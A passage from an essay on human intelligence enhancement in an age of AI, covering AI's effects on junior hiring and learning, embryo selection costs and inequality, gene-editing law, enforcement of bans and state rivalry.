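*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on hiring, using data on millions of American workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It compares workers in jobs that AI could do much of, such as programming and customer service, with workers of the same age in other jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the most exposed jobs held steady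 or grew.

Some of the decline may have had other causes, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. The pattern remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firm. That comparison accounts for firms that cut staff at all levels, but not for firms that had hired too many junior programmers.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) found a similar pattern in job histories and advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. From early 2023, firms that adopted AI began to employ fewer junior staff than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. Firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, so this study cannot establish the cause either.

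By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no effect of AI on pay or hours in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and could rule out an average change of more than about 2%. However, their data ended in 2024, when AI systems could complete far shorter tasks than they can now. An average across all ages could also hide losses among the youngest workers.

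In the rat race Sparrow expected from enhancement, employers want the newest recruits and lose interest in everyone older. The American results are nearly the opposite, because AI seems to have hurt the newest recruits first. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI can replace knowledge from books and courses more easily than what people learn on the job. If so, seniority may become more valuable for a while. But an accountancy firm that stops hiring trainees in 2026 will have few experienced accountants to promote in 2040, which will be a problem unless machines can do the senior work by then.

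National statistics show little sign of upheaval. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell slightly. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers usually lay off each month. The bank also estimated that data-centre building had added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend.

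The layoff count is a poor measure of AI's effect. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut jobs because of AI without saying so. The count also leaves out people who were never hired, and they matter most if the two American studies are right.

Even a collapse in junior hiring could be hard to see in total employment. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of all jobs and a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations. If employment in that group fell by 13%, only about 0.2% of all jobs would disappear, and some of the people affected would go back to university or find other work. Low unemployment is good evidence that AI had not yet caused mass job losses by late 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether a degree still leads to the career that students expected.

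### Learning with a machine's help

Longer schooling raised intelligence scores in several of the studies described earlier, so it matters whether AI helps pupils learn or saves them the effort of learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised mathematics with only their books and notes, some used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest used a tutoring version that gave hints written by teachers and avoided giving away answers.

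In practice sessions, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam that they all took without help, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group, while the tutor group did about as well as the book group. Many pupils had apparently asked the chatbot for answers, and they did not realise that they had learned less.

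The chatbot was based on GPT-4 and got only about half the problems right. A modern system would make far fewer mistakes, so pupils would learn fewer wrong methods from it. They would also have less reason to check its answers, which might make copying more tempting.

Adults can have the same trouble. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools and gave half the programmers an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster either. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

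Results are better when designers build the system to teach. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, and learned more than twice as much from the tutor in less time. The test came straight after the lesson, so the gain may not have lasted. In a 2025 trial at British secondary schools, pupils helped by Google's tutoring model solved 66% of the problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those helped by human tutors alone. Human tutors checked the model's messages before pupils saw them.

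The same technology could therefore widen or narrow the gaps between children, depending on how they use it. A teacher can require the tutoring version in class, but pupils can use an ordinary chatbot for homework. Essays and problem sets done at home are already poor evidence of what a pupil knows. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that education systems are struggling to keep up with AI. A child conceived now will not start school until about 2032, and nobody can say what schools will need to teach by then.

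### Whether human enhancement still matters

Human enhancement may no longer matter much. A gain of seven IQ points in 2045 seems small compared with how much machines may have improved in the nearly two decades before then. If firms can buy reasoning cheaply from machines, they may pay people less for it, just as few employers now pay for quick mental arithmetic.

That argument assumes AI will make human ability less important, and the evidence so far is mixed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed about 5,000 customer-service staff and found that an AI assistant helped the least experienced most, which would reduce the value of being clever. But in an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya, AI advice seemed to help those who were already doing well and harm those who were struggling. If AI increases the effect of good judgment, a few extra IQ points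 could become more valuable, at least while people still make the decisions.

AI progress could also stall. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but accepts that the supply of chips and electricity might limit progress, or that larger models might not develop good research judgment. Etingof and Gerovitch say that mathematicians could not go back to their old ways even if AI stopped improving today. A stall would give enhanced people time to affect the social order, but they would grow up in a world that machines had already changed.

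Other people draw the opposite conclusion, that society should hurry human enhancement because of AI. Benson-Tilsen, for example, hopes that people with IQs of about 205 could make AI safe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose that governments halt the development of more powerful AI and use the time to make people more intelligent, in the hope that those people can work out how to make AI safe.

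Cleverer people might also build dangerous AI sooner. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that enhancement would probably still help on balance. Engineers can make AI more powerful by trial and error, but they may get only one chance to control a machine far cleverer than themselves, so control depends more on foresight. This is plausible, but it assumes that enhanced people would choose to work on safety, when many might prefer the higher pay of building the next model.

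The bigger difficulty is how long enhanced children would take to grow up. Even if clinics could make embryos with a 30-point advantage tomorrow, the children would not be ready for research until about 2050, so they would be useful only if governments held AI back for more than twenty years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on slowing frontier AI, but a delay of a year or two would be far too short. Enhancing adults would be much quicker, but no drug or implant has yet been shown to raise their general intelligence.

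Even very clever people might struggle to supervise machines that work so fast. Someone with an IQ of 205 might understand the ideas in the Riemann proof far sooner than an ordinary mathematician, but would still have 17 million lines of code to read. They would probably need other machines to summarise it, and would have to decide whether to trust the summary. Implants would not solve this unless they sped up thought as well as communication.

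If powerful AI arrives first, it may instead bring human enhancement sooner by speeding up biological research. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that such AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. It might identify the DNA letters that affect intelligence, or work out how to give laboratory-made eggs the right chemical marks.

If AI made research ten times faster, the wait for enhanced adults would shrink by less than that, because the children would still have to grow up. Visscher's forecast for editing many variants implied that the first children would turn 20 in about 2076. Cutting the 30 years of research to three would move that date to about 2050.

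AI could make more difference to treatments for adults, which do not require waiting for a new generation. It might take only a few months to find a drug that improves reasoning, though the trial described earlier would still need about 280 volunteers and several more months. By the time a machine could find such a drug, it would probably also be doing much of the work that people had hoped the drug would help them do.

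## Who would get enhancement, and whether it could be stopped

Embryo selection costs more than most families can easily pay, and the people who can afford it tend to have good schools and jobs already. Several writers have argued that enhancement sold at such prices would make social classes more like castes.

### Young, Silver and Fukuyama

The British sociologist Michael Young popularized the word "meritocracy" with *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a satire set in the Britain of 2034, where schools and employers sort everyone by IQ and effort. Clever working-class children rise into the elite, which leaves the working class short of leaders. Those at the bottom can no longer blame a rigged system, so they come to believe they deserve their place. Elite parents with dull babies trade them for clever ones on a black market. The book ends in a revolt.

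Enhancement would let such parents keep their own baby and pay a clinic instead. It would also change how the losers felt. Someone who lost a job to an enhanced rival could say that the rival's parents had bought the advantage. That might make a low rank easier to bear, or make the revolt come sooner.

The Princeton biologist Lee Silver took the idea further in *Remaking Eden* (1997). He imagined an America of 2350 in which a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes and run business, research and the media. Everyone else is a "Natural" and does low-paid service work. The two classes seldom marry each other, and eventually they can no longer have children together.

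Silver's division depends heavily on whom people marry. If a woman with an inherited gain of seven IQ points marries an unenhanced man, their child inherits half of it on average, or 3.5 points. If that child also marries an unenhanced person, the grandchild inherits less than two points on average. If enhanced people marry only each other and choose among embryos in every generation, the gain could approach 28 points in about a century, though shrinking genetic variation would reduce it. Highly educated people already tend to marry each other, so a milder version of this is easy to imagine.

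The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried more about rights. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that people accept equal rights because they believe all humans, despite their differences in looks, wealth and intelligence, share an essential quality, which he called Factor X. If some families altered that quality, their descendants might claim more rights than everyone else.

People with IQs of 70 and 150 have one vote each, so a wide gap in ability does not by itself end equal rights. But governments have used low intelligence as a reason to take rights away. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded", and the Supreme Court approved the practice in 1927. The states later stopped, though the spread of intelligence had hardly changed. Equal rights therefore seem to depend more on politics than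 on the size of the gap, and a political change could weaken them again.

### Prices and subsidies

*Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) gives the prices that two American companies charge. Orchid Health charges $2,500 to screen each embryo, on top of about $15,000 for one cycle of IVF. Nucleus Genomics sells IVF and screening together for about $40,000, and a sample report on its website lists a future child's IQ as "+2 points", next to height and eye colour. The median patient gets about five embryos per cycle, so a couple who wanted ten would probably need two cycles. At Orchid's prices, they would pay $30,000 for IVF and $25,000 for screening. The total of $55,000 is about two-thirds of a typical American household's yearly income.

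Some customers care mainly about health. *Embryo selection and economic discounting* (Metacelsus, 2026) describes how one couple compared their embryos by predicted disease. Metacelsus argues that parents should give less weight to heart disease, because a boy born in 2027 would be unlikely to have symptoms until middle age, and treatment should be very different by 2072. A couple paying for intelligence could similarly ask how much seven IQ points will be worth in 2050 if machines do most of the reasoning.

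Optimists reply that most new technology goes to the rich first and then gets cheaper. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. But IVF has not become cheap in the same way, because much of the price is for doctors' and embryologists' time. Even if reading DNA were free, the couple above would still owe $30,000. Eggs grown from stem cells might eventually lower that bill.

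Governments could pay instead, as they do for schools. Israel already funds IVF for most women until they have two children. Giving every American couple a choice of ten embryos would cost about $200 billion a year, for roughly 3.6 million births at $55,000 each. The cost per child is equivalent to a little over three extra years of public school, at about $17,000 a year. Selection would cost about $7,900 per expected IQ point, compared with $4,000 to $15,500 per point for an extra year of school, using the range of estimates given earlier. These figures don't account for the other benefits of school, such as learning to read, or for the hormones that mothers would have to take for embryo selection.

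Fukuyama accepted that a democratic state might use the technology to enhance people at the bottom of society. He disliked the prospect, because the government would again be deciding what sort of people should be born. A subsidy would reduce the gap between rich and poor, but it would also make enhancement harder for a family to refuse.

### How an elite can change before the average does

If only wealthy parents could afford a treatment that adds seven IQ points, and 5% of births received it, the average for all births would rise by 0.35 points, which hardly anyone would notice. But the enhanced children would make up about 18% of people with IQs above 145.

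The reason is the shape of the bell curve. In a group with an average of 100, 0.135% of people reach 145, which is 45 points above average. If the average is 107, the gap shrinks to 38 points and about 0.565% reach 145. Out of a million births, the 50,000 enhanced children would include about 282 people above 145, and the other 950,000 would include about 1,282.

This calculation assumes that both groups would have had the same average without the treatment and that each has a standard deviation of 15. Neither assumption is quite right. Choosing the best of ten embryos would reduce the standard deviation among the chosen children to about 14.5 points, which would cut their share from 18% to about 15%.

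It matters much more that wealthy customers' children would probably have scored above average anyway. The table compares a case in which both groups would have had the same average without treatment with one in which the customers' children would have averaged 110 and everyone else's 100. The ten-point gap is deliberately generous, to make the effect clear.

| IQ above | Equal start, after the gain | Ten-point head start, before the gain | Ten-point head start, after the gain |
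|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 13% | 17% | 31% |
| 145 | 18% | 28% | 55% |
| 160 | 25% | 42% | 78% |

With the head start, 5% of families would already produce more than a quarter of people with IQs above 145, and the treatment would raise their share to more than half. The population average would rise by only 0.35 points, so a government that tracked only the average would miss the change.

But selected children's share of good jobs would not necessarily match their share of high scores. Based on Herasight's sibling data, choosing the best of ten embryos would move a child in the middle of the income distribution up only about five percentiles. The assumed 5% of babies is also about twice the share of American babies now born through IVF, and most of those babies' parents did not choose them by a score for intelligence. If ordinary patients lost embryos at the usual rate and their children gained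 only 1.5 points, these children would make up about 7% of people scoring above 145, assuming their average would otherwise have matched everyone else's.

### What people say they would choose

The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* describes a study of 1,467 American adults, led by Edmond Awad and published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers asked 735 of them which conditions they would test for during fertility treatment. They gave the rest genetic information about pairs of embryos and asked which they would implant.

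| Trait | Would test for it | Drop in the chance of picking an embryo with a raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

On average, about 61% were willing to test for the two non-medical traits. People given the information avoided low IQ almost as strongly as heart disease, and much more strongly than poor vision. In China, 623 adults made much the same choices.

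Awad thinks people are uneasy about asking for such information but use it once they have it. If he is right, people's choices depend largely on what clinics print on the report. D'Agostino had a similar experience when she imagined choosing between an embryo at higher risk of melanoma and one likely to have her green eyes. She chose in seconds, and it bothered her only later.

The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers presented every risk in the same clear format, though real predictions of intelligence are much weaker. They also asked about avoiding low IQ. Earlier surveys found less support, but they asked about seeking high IQ, which sounds more like ambition than caution. *Study Reveals Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* (Dutchen, 2024) describes a survey led by researchers at Harvard Medical School, in which about three-quarters of American adults approved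 of screening embryos for disease risk, but only about a third approved of screening for traits unrelated to disease.

Opinion also shifts easily. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that approval was 28 percentage points lower among people who first read a list of possible worries, such as unequal access and pressure to use the technology. Opinion varies between cultures too. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* reports that 55% of the Muslim undergraduates surveyed opposed polygenic screening and about 21% accepted it.

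### The rules on editing

Congress has blocked the approval process for creating gene-edited babies in the United States. It has never made creating one a crime, though news reports often call them illegal. A clinic would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to start a trial, and a clause in the yearly spending law stops the agency from considering any application that involves a heritable change to an embryo. The clause has been in the spending bill since fiscal 2016, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019).

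Congress has to renew this clause every year. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee put it back about two weeks later, as the Center for Genetics and Society recounts in *What Rider?*. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues found the same wording in the 2027 bill that passed on June 4, 2026 (*Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). In August, Senate appropriators proposed a stopgap law that would fund the government only until December 11, according to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 08.06.26* (2026). Such laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions.

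Other countries have firmer rules. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty that about 30 European countries have ratified, forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. Britain has not signed it, but British law bars clinics from implanting embryos with altered nuclear DNA. Scientists there may edit embryos for research with a licence, but must stop growing them after 14 days.

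China had only guidelines, with no real penalties, when He Jiankui edited human embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for "illegal medical practices" (NPR 2023). Since 2021, Chinese criminal law has specifically forbidden implanting an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. Official guidelines in 2024 repeated the ban on clinical use of germline editing.

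### The rules on selection and brain devices

Countries differ much more over embryo selection. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* contrasts Germany's legal caution with Israel's enthusiasm and America's reliance on markets. No US federal law limits which traits parents may select for. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the fertility regulator has approved, so parents there cannot choose embryos by predicted IQ.

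Australia's national guidelines allow embryo testing for three purposes: to avoid a condition that would severely limit the child's quality of life, to find a tissue match for a sick relative, or to improve the chance of a live birth. De Souza (2023) explains in *Testing Embryos for IQ* that testing for IQ fits none of these purposes, but she thinks there may be a case for changing the guidelines. Following John Stuart Mill, she starts from the view that the state should leave parents free to choose unless their choice harms the child or someone else.

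Professional bodies are stricter than American law. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 against offering polygenic screening of embryos as a clinical service, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Nucleus still sells its screening through American clinics. On editing, the three societies that thought research would take more than a decade also called for a ten-year international moratorium. Doctors who ignore such advice may lose the respect of colleagues and perhaps be successfully sued, but they would not necessarily lose their licences.

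The main international text on brain devices is a recommendation on neurotechnology that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. It recommends that governments protect the privacy of brain data, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns employers against using devices to monitor their staff's productivity. It is not binding, and a country could allow healthy adults to have implants without breaking any treaty.

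### Whether the bans have worked

Vinge argued that a government that banned an advance would only ensure that someone else got it first. Heritable gene editing has been a fair test of that claim since 2018, and so far the claim has failed. The three children born from embryos that He Jiankui edited are still the only gene-edited children anyone has announced. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but he did not go ahead without official approval. More than 40 countries have banned the practice outright, and none has openly dropped its ban to gain a lead.

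However, a ban on something that barely works is easy to maintain. If a clinic abroad could safely add 30 points to a child's IQ, many more parents would be willing to travel.

Some people are already challenging the limits on gene-edited babies. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the start-up Preventive might run experiments in countries where editing is legal, but the company says it is doing only preclinical research. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes outweigh the risks. He Jiankui has said he will resume his work. Hank Greely, a Stanford bioethicist, told Stein (2025) that he objects to bringing Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things into this field, because "the things you are breaking are babies".

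American policy could change too. Some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration might relax the rules because it supports IVF and dislikes regulation. But the House has kept the clause.

People have got around bans on selection more often. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients were asking clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data, which they have a legal right to see, and sending it to Herasight in the United States for ranking. A rule against choosing embryos by IQ then mainly stops people who cannot pay an American company, which is a serious problem for anyone who supports a ban in order to protect equality.

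Sex selection is the best precedent for a test that many parents want and that clinics can do cheaply. India outlawed tests for the sex of a fetus in 1994, but ultrasound machines were widely available, and by 2011 about 111 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a natural figure of about 105. South Korea had a similar ban from 1987. Its ratio rose above 116 in 1990 and returned to normal by about 2007, partly because the government enforced the law more strictly and partly because parents came to value daughters more. Embryo screening should be easier to police than ultrasound, since it requires IVF, but parents could quickly send an embryo's genetic data to another country for analysis.

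The record therefore suggests that governments can stop the implantation of edited embryos for some time, because the procedure requires a clinic, a skilled team and a pregnancy. They have much less control over how parents use information they already have. Pills would be even harder to control, because people already take stimulants without a medical need.

### Pressure on parents

Parents may not feel free to refuse enhancement even if the law allows them to. In autumn 2025 Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that once embryo screening is available, responsible parenting includes decisions that parents never used to face. A mother who declines screening has then made a choice that her child may one day ask about.

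Savulescu thinks parents do have such a responsibility. His principle of procreative beneficence holds that they have a significant moral reason to select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. The philosopher Michael Sandel replies that parents should receive children as gifts rather than choose them. De Souza objects, more practically, that nobody has a good method for ranking whole lives. A higher IQ may improve a life in some ways, but parents can't tell from predicted IQ alone which of two embryos would have the better life.

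There is some evidence that people would be more willing to use enhancement if others did. In a survey published in *Science*, 43% of Americans were willing to screen embryos for intelligence, and a third were likely to edit them to improve a child's chances of university admission, according to Progress Educational Trust. People became more willing when the researchers told them that most others in their position used the service (Medical Xpress, 2023). The effect was modest, but it came from a single sentence in a questionnaire, and seeing half the parents at a school use the service would probably be more persuasive.

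### Rivalry between states

Governments might promote enhancement as well as forbid it. In 1984 Singapore gave the children of mothers with degrees priority in school admissions, because its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, feared that the country would have fewer talented people if educated women had few children. The policy was so unpopular that the government dropped it the next year.

Fear of rivals has sometimes been exaggerated. In 2013 Western journalists reported that China was trying to engineer "genius babies", because the Chinese company BGI was collecting DNA from people with very high test scores. BGI was looking for genetic variants linked to intelligence, and no state breeding programme has come to light since.

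American politicians worry about China's progress in biotechnology. According to a House committee report described by Newberger and colleagues, China supplied 48% of the new medicines licensed worldwide in 2025, up from 5% five years earlier. In response, the committee told the FDA to refuse early trial data from Chinese sites. It did not suggest competing with China over edited embryos, and the accompanying bill kept the bar on them.

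Governments may compete less over embryo enhancement than over other technologies because the reward comes so late. A government that began enhancing embryos in 2030 would get its first enhanced scientists in the 2050s, long after the ministers responsible had left office. It would also need thousands of women to go through IVF, and their children might emigrate. It could get more intelligence sooner by buying computers.
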